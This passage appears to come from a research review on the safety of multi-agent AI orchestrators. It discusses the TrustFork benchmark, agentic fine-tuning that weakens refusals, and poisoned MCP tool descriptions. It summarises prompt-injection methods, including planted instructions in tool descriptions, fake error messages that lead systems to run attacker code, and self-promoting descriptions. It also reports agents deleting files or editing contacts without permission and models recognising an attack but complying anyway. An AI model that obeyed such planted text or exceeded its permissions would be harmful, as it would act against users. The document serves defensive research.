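Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, found less reason for alarm. Their scanner flagged 22% of 211,575 pairs of individually safe skills as risky, but a human check of 200 examples suggested only about 18% of its warnings were valid. As a control, they also gave six DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models the same explicit request to download and run a suspicious program, and changed only which skills the agent had.

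| Installed skills | Complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| First skill of a risky pair | 12 of 18 |
| Second skill of the pair | 11 of 18 |
| Unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| Risky pair | 11 of 18 |

The models were most compliant when they had no skills, but compliance depended far more on which model received the request. In another test with nine attempts per model, three of the six models complied every time and one complied fully only once.

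This control matters for every claim that combining safe parts makes an unsafe system, because one of the parts might have done the same harm alone. Without the first row of the table, compliance in 11 of 18 cases would have looked like evidence that two safe skills make an unsafe agent. Jones and colleagues ran the equivalent comparison, and the results support their conclusion much more strongly for Llama 2 70B than for Mixtral.

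The control also has weaknesses. Compliance without skills was already 94%, so a risky pair could hardly have raised it. The models also wrote replies without running any tools, so the skills couldn't enable any new actions. The result shows that an explicit request can be enough to produce compliance, but it leaves open whether a combination adds danger when the request is innocent. Zhou and colleagues' gap between selected and random pairs suggests that it does. To settle the question, researchers could run those innocent prompts with working tools and compare agents that have both skills, only one, or neither.

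### Whether training an orchestrator weakens its refusals

Claim 3 would be false if orchestrators reliably refused harmful tasks. Trained orchestrators usually start from a general model that has some safety training, but learning to use tools may weaken the effect of that training.

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained five models on harmless examples of web browsing or programming. All five then completed more harmful tasks. On web tasks, the share of harmful tasks completed by Llama-3.1-8B rose from 24% to 62%, while its refusals fell from 32% to 8%. On programming tasks, refusals fell in every model, from 20% to 3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash but only from 40% to 37% for GPT-4o-mini.

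Weaker refusals don't explain the whole increase. After training, Qwen2.5-7B refused more of the harmful web tasks (13%, up from 3%) but completed four times as many (57%, up from 14%) because it had become better at using websites.

The loss of refusals also seems partly reversible. Before training, every refusal by Llama-3.1-8B in the web test began with "I cannot", and training made the model much more likely to begin its reply with an action. Hahm and colleagues built a program that finds a short phrase to insert at the start of each reply. Inserting the phrase raised refusals by an average of 68% on web tasks and 45% on programming tasks, and reduced performance on harmless tasks by only 1.8%.

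Training on tool calls may have similar effects. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), every fine-tuned model did worse on four general safety benchmarks, including a model trained on ToolACE, a public collection of tool-calling examples. But the models differed in how badly they behaved as agents, so a general safety score is a poor guide to what an orchestrator will do with its tools.

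None of these models was an orchestrator, and Hahm and colleagues' models learned by imitating examples, whereas most trained orchestrators learn by reinforcement. ToolOrchestra's reward has no safety term, so training does nothing in particular to preserve refusals. The closest evidence is Su and colleagues' test with planted instructions, but resisting those is a different skill from refusing a user's own request. The test also compared the trained model with larger models, not with Qwen3-8B before training.

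A direct test would be easy to run because the weights of both models are public. Researchers could give Qwen3-8B and Orchestrator-8B the same harmful requests and the same pool, then count refusals and completed tasks separately. If they counted only completed tasks, they could not tell fewer refusals from greater skill, as the example of Qwen2.5-7B shows.

### When the orchestrator or a worker stops the harm

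The main reason for optimism is that the orchestrator receives the user's whole request and can refuse before any worker sees it. Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025) found in *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* that it often does. They compared a single GPT-4o agent with systems that used GPT-4o as both orchestrator and worker. The table shows two of these systems, built with the software frameworks Magentic-One and LangGraph. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful tasks refused, either at once or partway through, followed by the percentage fully completed.

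| Type of task (benchmark) | Single agent | Magentic-One | LangGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful use of tools (AgentHarm) | 40.4 / 57.3 | 56.2 / 29.0 | 79.5 / 19.0 |
| Harmful web tasks (SafeArena) | 20.0 / 46.0 | 30.0 / 33.6 | 58.0 / 16.8 |
| Risky code (RedCode) | 27.6 / 62.5 | 3.6 / 83.7 | 11.9 / 52.8 |
| Planted instructions (ASB) | 6.5 / 81.5 | 3.2 / 92.5 | 23.2 / 75.6 |

On the first two benchmarks, both composed systems refused more often than the single agent and completed fewer harmful tasks, but on risky code both refused less often. LangGraph completed fewer of the risky-code tasks mainly because it failed at more of them. Combining copies of the same model can therefore make a system safer or less safe.

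How much information the orchestrator gives its workers seems to explain some of the difference. LangGraph passes on the full context and lets a worker take several actions in a row, while Magentic-One assigns one action at a time, such as clicking a button. Ding and colleagues tested this more directly by varying the size of the subtasks in 80 dangerous tasks. Their orchestrator refused five tasks when each subtask allowed two actions, and 15 when one subtask covered the whole job. Having to describe the entire plan apparently made the danger easier to detect. Larger subtasks are a simple improvement, but even with them the orchestrator did not refuse 65 of the 80 tasks.

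Workers can sometimes make up for a weak orchestrator. When Arora and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the smaller Qwen3-30B throughout, the LangGraph orchestrator went from stopping 79% of the AgentHarm tasks to 43%, and one built with OpenAI's framework went from 87% to 6%. The workers stopped a further 38% in the LangGraph system and 59% in the OpenAI one, because the requests still looked harmful when they arrived. On risky code, the Qwen orchestrators stopped nothing and the workers stopped very little. The small orchestrators described earlier, with four to eight billion parameters, might be even worse at recognising harmful tasks.

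None of this helps if the attacker controls the orchestrator. An attacker can choose an open model that never refuses, or write the subtasks by hand, and then only the companies that provide the worker models can intervene. Brown and colleagues report promising results from tracking each user's requests over time instead of judging them one by one. An attacker could respond by spreading the requests over several accounts or several companies' models. A system built from many companies' models already spreads requests across companies by design.

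The other hopeful argument is that workers from different developers may make different mistakes, so one could catch what another missed, and a strong orchestrator could check them all. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested whether a strong orchestrator catches its workers' mistakes. They planted forged records among genuine ones in a folder and asked 180 questions about the contents. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, was misled once when it searched the folder itself, 75 times when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on its behalf, and never when another copy of Opus 5 did.

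Haiku 4.5 alone was misled 136 times, so the orchestrator improved on its worker, and the paper's title overstates this result. But much of the evidence of forgery never reached the orchestrator. Opus 5 detected that the forged record lacked a proper source every time it opened the file, while Haiku's reports mentioned this in only 96 of 180 cases. The orchestrator was misled in 21 of those 96 cases, compared with 54 of the other 84.

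Wang and Mannby also made the setup harsher than necessary by removing the orchestrator's own access to the files. An orchestrator that could open a few originals might have caught many more forgeries. The attack didn't work in a code repository, where checking was easy.

This experiment varied how capable the worker was, not how different it was from the orchestrator. To find out whether diversity helps, researchers could pair a worker with an equally capable model from another developer, pair it with a second copy of itself, and count how often both models in each pair make the same mistake.

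## Whether an orchestrator follows evidence or the identity of its workers

Workers from different developers may catch one another's mistakes, but that protects the user only if the orchestrator acts on what they find. When workers disagree, an orchestrator can weigh the evidence in their reports or go by each worker's *displayed identity*, the label that gives its model name, family or tier. Labels are useful because a developer's best model is usually more reliable than its cheapest. But a label can be wrong or forged, and even a correct one doesn't show whether the worker has just read a malicious web page.

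In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether orchestrators follow evidence or worker identity, and concluded that displayed identity often decides which worker ends up in control. Their results are fairly good evidence that orchestrators keep relying on a risky worker after contradicting evidence arrives, but much weaker evidence that displayed identity is the cause.

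### The TrustFork benchmark

The TrustFork benchmark starts from 30 scenarios that combine an ordinary request with a hidden danger, such as a web page containing an instruction to delete a file. The orchestrator can't open or change files itself, so it has to act through four workers. One worker has a secret risky goal and may ignore the danger, carry out the attack or try to gain control of important work. The other three have goals aligned with the user's.

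Each scenario has 63 versions, one for each combination of the three risky goals, three rules for consulting workers, and seven ways of labelling the workers. The orchestrator may consult as many workers as it likes, exactly two, or all four. The labels may be hidden, or they may give a true or false version of one fact about each worker: its model name, its tier ("frontier" or "efficient"), or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family. A false label changes only what the orchestrator is shown, and the harness still sends the call to the same model.

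Mao and colleagues ran the resulting 1,890 tasks on 16 systems, using a stronger and a weaker orchestrator from each of the GPT, Kimi, GLM and Minimax families. All eight orchestrators ran in the OpenCode harness, four also ran in OpenClaw, and four in Pi. Of 30,240 runs, 27,826 were valid, meaning that the orchestrator had consulted the required number of workers. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged the responses and trajectories.

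### Four stages of authority

Mao and colleagues track a worker's authority through four stages: which worker receives the work (*scope*), which worker checks it (*verification*), whose recommendation the orchestrator accepts (*adoption*), and whose response governs the changes the orchestrator allows (*execution*). A risky worker has *captured authority* if the orchestrator adopts or executes its response despite contradicting evidence.

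In one example, a user asks for documentation of an installed skill and says not to change how it behaves. The skill contains malicious instructions. The orchestrator, GPT-5.6-Luna, assigns the writing to a worker correctly labelled as GPT-5.6-Sol, a member of its own family (scope). A worker labelled Kimi-K3 reviews the result and warns that the malicious instructions still work (verification). The orchestrator forwards the warning to the first worker, which leaves the instructions in place. The orchestrator then accepts the first worker's version (adoption), which stays on the system (execution).

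Another worker's warning was correct, so this is a clear failure. It is harder to tell whether the family label caused it, because the first worker already had the job and the user had asked for no change in behaviour.

### What the 72% figure measures

When evidence contradicted the risky response, orchestrators still acted on that response in 72.0% of cases, averaged across 16 systems whose rates ranged from 48.0% to 100.0%. This average excludes the many runs in which no contradicting evidence arrived. In OpenCode, 73.2% of tasks produced no evidence against any worker when the orchestrator could consult workers freely, and 48.8% produced none even when it consulted all four workers.

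Mao and colleagues list 760 trajectories in which a worker kept its authority after evidence contradicted it. If those are the cases behind the 72.0%, contradicting evidence arrived in only about 1,050 runs, or roughly 66 per system, so the rates for individual systems are uncertain.

The rate of captured authority is also a poor guide to how much harm a system does. The table compares this rate with the average final harm across all valid runs in OpenCode. Final harm is a score from 0 to 100 for the state at the end of a run.

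| Orchestrator | Final harm | Captured authority (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 20.5 | 48.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 27.6 | 75.1 |
| Kimi-K3 | 12.6 | 92.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 13.6 | 100.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 34.3 | 86.1 |

The two Kimi models left the least harm on average but had the highest rates of captured authority. This is possible because captured authority is measured only over runs where contradicting evidence arrives, while harm is averaged over all runs. Suppose such evidence arrives in 40 of 1,000 runs and the orchestrator acts on the risky response in all 40. Its rate of captured authority is 100%, but even if all 40 runs ended in the worst possible state, they would add only four points to average harm. An orchestrator can also adopt a risky worker's response without causing harm, for instance when the dangerous step fails.

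A low harm score can therefore hide a weakness that would matter more if contradictions were common. But a captured run doesn't always mean that the orchestrator ignored a warning. In the paper's example of authority persisting after contradiction, two workers read a web page and both followed its instruction to delete a file, but they also returned the information the user had asked for. The judge could see the deletions because it read the full trajectory, while the orchestrator may have received only two accurate summaries. The labels were hidden in that run, so displayed identity can't explain the result.

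The judge was reasonably accurate. Its labels for captured authority matched those of human experts in 92.7% of 96 trajectories, leaving seven disagreements. That is fairly many given that the published agreement statistics imply only about 15 captured runs in the sample.

### Whether the labels caused the failures

Orchestrators obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were true and in 74.6% when the labels were reversed. These figures can't cover every task, because the orchestrator must consult all four workers in a third of them and so should receive the risky response at least that often, whatever the labels are.

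The later stages show smaller changes. With the family labels reversed, the risky worker received work in 77.7% of OpenCode tasks, up from 62.3%, and its response governed execution in 25.3%, up from 18.1%. Swapping two workers' model names had a similar effect on how often the risky worker received work (64.2% to 79.1%). Reversing the tiers made less difference, raising the share of tasks in which the risky worker's response governed execution from 14.6% to 18.5%.

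Mao and colleagues attribute these changes to the labels alone, but their examples compare tasks that differ in other ways. In one pair, the risky worker is fourth on the list when the labels are true and first when they are false. Orchestrators in the paper's examples usually call the first worker first, so position could explain the difference. In two other pairs, all four workers in the false-label run are the same model with the same false label, so the label can't have made the risky worker stand out. Averaging over scenarios wouldn't remove such differences, because each of the 63 versions uses the same mix of workers in every scenario.

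A cleaner experiment would run each task twice with the same models in the same order and change only the labels. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with judges instead of orchestrators. Ten models scored sets of story ideas on a seven-point scale, with each set labelled as either the judge's own selection or another model's. The "own" label raised average scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points on each of four criteria, whichever model had made the selection. Without labels, the judges' apparent preference for their own selections disappeared once the researchers controlled for quality and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores.

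Specific names can have larger effects. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Gemini's preference for text labelled as Claude's rose from 11% to 51% when the labels were false. Labels plausibly influence orchestrators too, but both experiments asked for judgments of taste, where a judge has little other evidence.

Models don't always favour themselves, either. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied models that answer a question, read another model's answer and then answer again. When the two disagreed, the researchers measured how often a model switched to its peer's answer (conformity) and how often it kept its own (obstinacy). They then compared the difference with and without labels:

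identity bias = (conformity − obstinacy) with labels − (conformity − obstinacy) without labels.

On medical questions, when labels showed which model gave each answer, Qwen2.5-32B switched to its peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2% of the time, a difference of 0.608. Without labels, the difference was 0.024. The identity bias is the gap between these two differences, 0.584. The bias favoured the peer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. An orchestrator may therefore defer to a worker just because the answer came from another model.

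A worker's role can influence an orchestrator as much as its name does. Wang and Mannby presented the same false report to models in two ways. The models accepted it in 102 of 120 cases when it came as a worker's result, but in only 18 of 39 when it came as a message from a peer. This suggests that orchestrators treat their workers' results as established fact, even without a famous model name attached.

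### Consulting more workers

Consulting every worker should help if orchestrators fail because they hear from too few. In TrustFork, it made orchestrators adopt unsafe advice less often but did less to reduce propagation, in which the danger persists to the end of the run. Among OpenCode tasks in which at least one worker returned an unsafe response, orchestrators adopted unsafe advice in 63.8% when they could choose which workers to consult and in 33.5% when they had to consult all four. Propagation fell by only about five points from 28.6%, and it rose slightly for GLM-4.7 and Minimax-M3.

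One reason is that extra workers often supported the risky response. Consulting all four workers raised the share of tasks with evidence against that response from 16.2% to 35.2%, but it also raised the share with evidence for it from 39.0% to 64.5%. When the orchestrator consulted all four and at least one recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but determined the outcome in only 25.0%.

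Another likely reason is that workers can do damage before the orchestrator has decided anything. In one run, a worker followed an instruction on a web page and changed a phone number in the user's contacts before the orchestrator had given it permission to write anything for the task. Overall, workers carried out the dangerous action in 12.2% of tasks in which the orchestrator did not adopt the unsafe advice, compared with 42.6% of tasks in which it did. Consulting more workers gives more of them the chance to act on a malicious instruction. Giving workers read-only access until the orchestrator has compared their reports might prevent this, although Mao and colleagues didn't test it.

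Timing also made a large difference. When all four workers responded and contradicting evidence arrived, the danger persisted in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator changed course before the first action, and in 56.5% if it changed course after it. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

TrustFork also gives some support to the idea that a worker checks an orchestrator better if the two come from different developers. Orchestrators still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks after a correction from a worker in their own family, compared with 3.3% after a correction from another family. But other evidence still supported the risky response in 47.4% of the same-family cases and in none of the others, which could explain much of the gap.

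### The role of the harness

An orchestrator can consider only the reports that the harness delivers. A safer response reached the orchestrator in 65.6% of OpenCode tasks, 51.3% of Pi tasks and 20.0% of OpenClaw tasks. Independent checks before action were also most common in OpenCode (46.8%) and least common in OpenClaw (19.0%). In one OpenClaw run, the orchestrator asked one worker to inspect a suspicious archive and another to install it. A rate limit blocked the inspection report, and the installation went ahead. The orchestrator then checked only that the installed files existed.

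These averages exaggerate the effect of the harness because they cover different orchestrators. The two Minimax models ran in all three harnesses, which allows a fairer comparison. Each cell gives final harm, then the rate of captured authority.

| Orchestrator | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M3 | 17.6 / 77.7 | 16.7 / 48.0 | 20.6 / 65.3 |
| Minimax-M2.5 | 31.3 / 76.0 | 42.0 / 90.9 | 33.2 / 83.1 |

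OpenClaw was the worst harness for the weaker model but the best for the stronger one. The stronger model's advantage in OpenClaw may come partly from getting less done, since its score for lost usefulness was 51.1 there, compared with 14.8 in OpenCode. A safety test of an orchestrator in one harness is therefore weak evidence about the same orchestrator in another.

### Three defences

Mao and colleagues tested three defences with Minimax-M3 in each harness. The first hides identity by replacing each worker's label with a letter and removing model names from the text it returns. The second attests identity, so the orchestrator sees a label only after the harness confirms that it matches the real model. The third requires a worker to make a fresh read-only check before every action that changes something. The table gives the score for failing to recognise the danger, followed by final harm,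 and lower is better for both.

| Defence | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 / 17.6 | 25.7 / 16.7 | 23.1 / 20.6 |
| Hidden identity | 16.0 / 18.1 | 19.5 / 14.4 | 14.0 / 22.1 |
| Attested identity | 20.6 / 24.1 | 26.6 / 16.9 | 15.1 / 23.4 |
| Check before action | 13.4 / 17.3 | 32.0 / 17.7 | 15.2 / 21.6 |

Hiding workers' identities was the most consistent defence, improving scores in 20 of 24 comparisons across eight measures. It made orchestrators noticeably better at recognising danger, but final harm rose slightly in two of the three harnesses. The score for giving a worker authority that the evidence didn't support hardly changed (from 4.7 to 4.6 in OpenCode, for example). If identity labels were the main reason for misplaced authority, hiding them should have lowered that score much more. The comparison doesn't include the rate of captured authority.

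Attestation stops an attacker from forging a label, but final harm rose in every harness, by 0.2 to 6.5 points. A genuine label identifies the working model but does not show that its advice is safe, and confirming the model's identity may make the advice seem more credible. Checks before action improved most measures in OpenCode and Pi but worsened six of eight in OpenClaw, where safer responses often did not arrive. The checks also increased the time per task in OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds.

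Hiding workers' identities makes routing harder, because an orchestrator needs to know what each worker does well. Anonymous profiles like those in E³-Orch are a compromise that keeps the ability ratings but removes the names. Choi and colleagues found that removing identity labels from debates left accuracy largely unchanged, but their agents were mostly copies of one model, so the labels contained little useful information.

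Letting the orchestrator see the original evidence may work better than any of these defences. Wang and Mannby gave five models a report from a worker that an attacker had misled. With nothing else to go on, the models repeated the worker's error in 95% to 98% of cases. When they could also check the report against the original record, they made no errors in 780 cases. TrustFork prevents this check by banning orchestrators from opening files, so it may make them look more dependent on their workers than they would be in ordinary use.

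In a real coding harness, a much simpler measure also worked. Warning that the files might be unreliable reduced errors from 15 of 40 to 1 of 40, and requiring the worker to quote the original record reduced them to 3 of 40. The difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

### Reliance based on a track record

An orchestrator could also judge its workers by their past results. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, tested this with a game in which four agents need a shared password to escape. An agent can pay a coin to check a teammate's part of the password or rely on it unchecked, but an agent that submits a wrong password dies. When one teammate was always correct, four of the six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, made 60% to 85% fewer checks than versions without memory of earlier games. Two smaller models adjusted little or not at all.

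Constant checking did not make teams safer. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept making almost six checks per game, and nearly all its deaths came from indecision. This is partly because of the game's rules, under which one agent dies at random in any round when nobody submits a password. But delays do harm outside the game too. The results suggest that capable models can learn which workers need less checking. However, if a worker that has been reliable for months then reads a poisoned file, its good record would offer little protection.

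### Whether the result holds for small trained orchestrators

TrustFork's orchestrators were general models that had not been trained with a particular pool of workers. An orchestrator like ToolOrchestra's might do worse. In TrustFork, the weaker orchestrator in each family was slower to revise its decisions after new evidence. Training could add to the problem if the same named worker is usually right, because the orchestrator can then learn to rely on the name. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, found that this can happen when training rewards agents for choosing better products, hotels or papers. In their tests, 12 models still chose an item from a preferred source about two-thirds of the time when it met one requirement fewer than an item from a disfavoured source.

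Experiments with small models point to a different danger. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train three-billion-parameter models to answer questions with help from two peers. In training, one peer was always right and the other always wrong. The model also saw the peers' answers to five earlier questions. The researchers then swapped which peer was right or made both wrong. The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on mathematics problems after training.

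| Test | Peers' answers only | Answers and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 73.0% | 86.5% |
| Reliability reversed | 62.2% | 81.1% |
| Both peers wrong | 5.4% | 48.7% |

Reversing the peers' reliability did limited damage to the model's performance, so the model relied mainly on their current answers and not on their records. But when both peers were wrong, it did much worse than the 64.9% the same base model reached when trained without peers. One peer had always been right in training, so the model never needed to reject both. ToolOrchestra's reward for correct answers could have a similar effect if its workers rarely agreed on a wrong answer.

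Song, Pala and colleagues also found, in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025), that GRPO training with other agents' answers in the prompt gave the best overall performance but made models less robust to those agents' influence than untrained ones. Neither experiment involved delegation or permission to change files. Changing the reward may help. Zhou and colleagues propose separating the judgement of which peer is reliable from the final answer and rewarding that judgement directly.

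A direct test could compare Orchestrator-8B with untrained Qwen3-8B on tasks with a planted risky worker. Researchers would keep the models and their order fixed, and give the risky worker a true label, a more prestigious false label or no label. They should count only runs in which the orchestrator receives text containing a clear contradiction. With about 400 such runs per condition, they could reliably detect a ten-point difference.

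The test also needs cases in which the worker's objection is false. In TrustFork, the risky worker is always the one that deserves rejection, so an orchestrator could score well by siding with any worker that objects. An attacker who controlled one worker could then block such an orchestrator's legitimate work by raising false alarms. An orchestrator that follows evidence should accept correct objections and reject false ones at about the same rates however the workers are labeled.

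If the prestigious label changed Orchestrator-8B's decisions much more than Qwen3-8B's, training would have increased its reliance on worker identity. If labels made little difference but Orchestrator-8B still acted on most contradicted responses, hiding the labels would not solve the problem. Its developers would need to train it to use contradicting evidence or give it access to the originals.

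## Descriptions of new tools as a way to mislead an orchestrator

Before an orchestrator calls a new tool for the first time, it usually has only the tool's description, so whoever writes the description can mislead it. The orchestrator can sometimes check a worker's report against the original files, but it has no similar check for a tool it has never used. If it ignored descriptions, it would be hard to mislead this way, but it couldn't use new tools sensibly.

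A tool's description may be wrong by mistake or out of date. Its author may also have written it to draw calls away from rival tools, or planted instructions in it to take control of the orchestrator. Careful reading can expose planted instructions, because honest descriptions rarely contain anything like them, but it can't expose a plausible false claim. If two tools have the same description but it is true of only one, an orchestrator has to treat them alike until it calls them or learns about them from another source.

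### How descriptions reach the orchestrator

Many developers connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in late 2024. A developer publishes an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools, and users often find it through a registry, a public catalogue of tools. The harness gets the names, input formats and free-text descriptions of the tools from each server and copies them into the orchestrator's prompt. It later adds whatever the tools return. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) examined eleven frameworks for building harnesses and found that none checked descriptions for planted instructions.

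Agent cards, part of the Agent2Agent protocol that Google released in April 2025, do a similar job for workers. An organisation publishes a card for a worker at a standard web address. The card lists the worker's name, description and skills, and how to call it. An orchestrator can read the card and choose the worker without human review.

This kind of open discovery is still rare. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) checked 36.1 million web domains for cards and found 310 valid ones. Two reviewers judged 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card was mostly ordinary marketing, but it contained a sentence telling readers to make its agent their top recommendation for certain cryptocurrency tools. The reviewers judged only the text of the cards, so the study doesn't show how many of the other agents behave as described.

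### Descriptions that are wrong by accident

Honest errors in tool descriptions are common. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. They found mismatches in 1,907 tools, about 10%, and at least one mismatch in 35% of servers. Another 11% of the tools had no description.

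In the most common mismatch, the description included something the code didn't do. One tool was described as asking for the user's approval before placing an order on an exchange, but it placed the order immediately. About a quarter of the mismatches were undeclared side effects. For example, a tool described as converting PDF files locally uploaded them to an outside service. An orchestrator may notice an exaggerated description when the result is poor, but it can't detect an undeclared upload from the result.

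The true number of mismatches is probably somewhat higher. When Shi and colleagues checked 200 of the about 15,000 tools that their method had passed, they found mismatches in five, so the method may have missed nearly 400 in total. But they counted misdescribed tools, not failed tasks, and they didn't measure how often anyone used these tools.

### Descriptions written to win calls

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, measured how much advertising affects a model's choices. They gave models simple requests and two copies of the tool needed to answer them. The copies worked identically, but one had extra text in its description. The researchers ran every test in both orders because position strongly affected the results. With identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first copy in 80% of cases and the second in 14%. For each model, the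 table's first figure is how often it correctly used the edited copy, and the second is how often it correctly used the original. A model could use both copies in the same case.

| Addition to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to be the most effective function, to be called whenever possible | 78.3% / 10.5% | 66.9% / 8.5% |
| Claim of active maintenance | 79.7% / 18.6% | 47.7% / 27.1% |
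| Example of use | 47.3% / 41.9% | 46.7% / 29.3% |
| "Trusted by OpenAI" | 55.2% / 42.2% | 39.0% / 36.8% |
| Several additions combined | 75.6% / 6.2% | 69.6% / 6.2% |

In a wider test, describing a copy of a tool as the most effective made all ten models more likely to use it than the original. OpenAI's o4-mini correctly used the copy with this claim in 87% of cases and the original in none. Seven of the ten models had seven or eight billion parameters, about the size of many trained orchestrators.

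But both copies did the same job, so a model lost nothing by choosing the advertised one. The experiment shows that wording easily sways a model's choice between equivalent tools. It doesn't measure how often wording would make a model choose a worse tool.

A real example suggests that advertising in a tool's description can override a user's wishes. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two MCP servers, Context7 and Exa, that both find programming documentation. The description of Exa's tool praised its quality and strongly encouraged models to use it for any task involving code. In the paper's example, a model called Exa's tool even though the user had asked for Context7.

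### Hostile instructions in descriptions

A malicious description can do harm even if the orchestrator never calls the tool it belongs to. The orchestrator reads every description before it chooses a tool, so one tool's description can change how the orchestrator uses another tool. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) gives the example of a description that makes a model use a genuine email tool to send an email to the wrong recipient.

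Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks in *MCPTox*, using the tools of 45 real MCP servers. On average, models followed the planted instructions in 36.5% of cases, and OpenAI's o1-mini did so in 72.8%. Every model explicitly refused in fewer than 3% of cases. Larger models and models with reasoning switched on were often easier to mislead, perhaps because they were better at following instructions.

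One of the models was Qwen3-8B, the base model for Orchestrator-8B. It followed the instructions in 41.8% of cases with reasoning and 14.0% without. Orchestrator-8B reasons before it makes a call, so the higher figure is probably the better estimate of its rate before ToolOrchestra's training. That training could have raised or lowered the rate.

Newer models vary widely in their vulnerability to attack. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attacks on 18 models, using the eleven frameworks and a setup with no framework. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of valid runs, with rates of 0.4% for Claude Fable 5, the lowest, 12.4% for GPT-5.5, and 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, the highest. In four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model identified the attack in its reply and then made the harmful call anyway.

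The low attack success rates in Shaikh and Montaruli's study should be read with some caution. DeepSeek-R1 followed planted instructions in 70.9% of Wang and colleagues' cases, but attacks succeeded in only 3.6% of its runs in Shaikh and Montaruli's study. The two studies used different attacks, and Shaikh and Montaruli didn't test whether the models could complete the tasks without an attack, so a model that rarely managed to call any tool would look resistant. Their attacks also came from published techniques, which newer models may have seen in training.

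The study's count of actual thefts, by contrast, may understate the risk. Only 12% ended with a confirmed theft of the planted secret, but about half of the successful attacks involved calls to the attacker's own dummy tools, which couldn't transmit anything, though real versions could have.

### Hostile instructions in returned results

Hostile text can also reach the orchestrator after a call, through a worker that is functioning correctly. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025), a worker opened a web page or file containing a fake error message with instructions for getting around the supposed problem. The worker reported the error, and the orchestrator directed the system to follow the instructions, which ran the attacker's code.

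The attack succeeded in an average of 45% to 64% of trials with hostile web pages, depending on the orchestrator. More familiar types of planted commands almost never worked. GPT-4o never ran malicious code when a user asked for it directly, yet systems built on GPT-4o ran it in 58% to 90% of the web trials. The other models tested were GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini 1.5. These are all older models, so current systems may do much better.

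This attack is hard to rule out because an orchestrator needs to respond to errors. A model that learns unfamiliar tools by trial and error, like the ones Gao and colleagues trained, has to rely on error messages, and an attacker may have written some of them.

### Defences and their cost to generality

An orchestrator that rejected every new tool would be safe from misleading descriptions of new tools, but it would lose the benefit of transfer. Each defence therefore has to be judged partly by whether it still lets the orchestrator use a new tool on the day the tool appears.

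**Approved lists** do worst on this test, because a new tool has to wait for someone to check it. A thorough check of the code could catch all three kinds of misleading description, but its results can go out of date. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) points out that MCP doesn't tie a tool to a fixed version of its description, so a server can change after an audit. A harness could store a fingerprint of the approved text and block the tool if the text changes. But this would also block tools with honest corrections until someone approved them, and it wouldn't detect changes to the code if the description stayed the same.

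**Signed descriptions** let an orchestrator use a new tool immediately if its publisher is already trusted. A signature shows who published a description and whether anyone has altered it. This should help against impostors like the one in *MCPSecBench* (2025), where all three applications chose a malicious tool with nearly the same name as the genuine one. But a signed description can still be false, as Guirao Aguilera and colleagues stress, and a signature does little to establish trust in a good tool from an unknown publisher.

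Automatic scanning takes seconds and works for any publisher, but it misses many attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli's simple scanner, which checked for commands, encoded text and unusual length, rejected 20 of their 45 attacks. It also flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions, six of them because they mentioned a related tool for legitimate reasons. A scanner that checks descriptions one at a time may also miss an attack that spreads its instructions across several descriptions. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) mentions this method in its review of the field.

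Language models are better scanners, although some wrongly flag many harmless cards. On the 310 real agent cards, GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious ones and wrongly flagged 14 harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but wrongly flagged 129. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues gave the scanning model no tools or memory, so at worst a hostile card would be approved.

**Descriptions written from observed behaviour** deal with false claims more directly. Ye and colleagues' system, TRUSTDESC, ignores the developer's description and writes a new one from the tool's code. It first removes comments and shortens long names in the code, since an attacker could use either to mislead the system. It then runs test tasks and deletes any claim they show to be false. With Gemini 3 Flash, this took about 26 seconds and 1.3 US cents per tool, so it would hardly delay the addition of a new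 tool.

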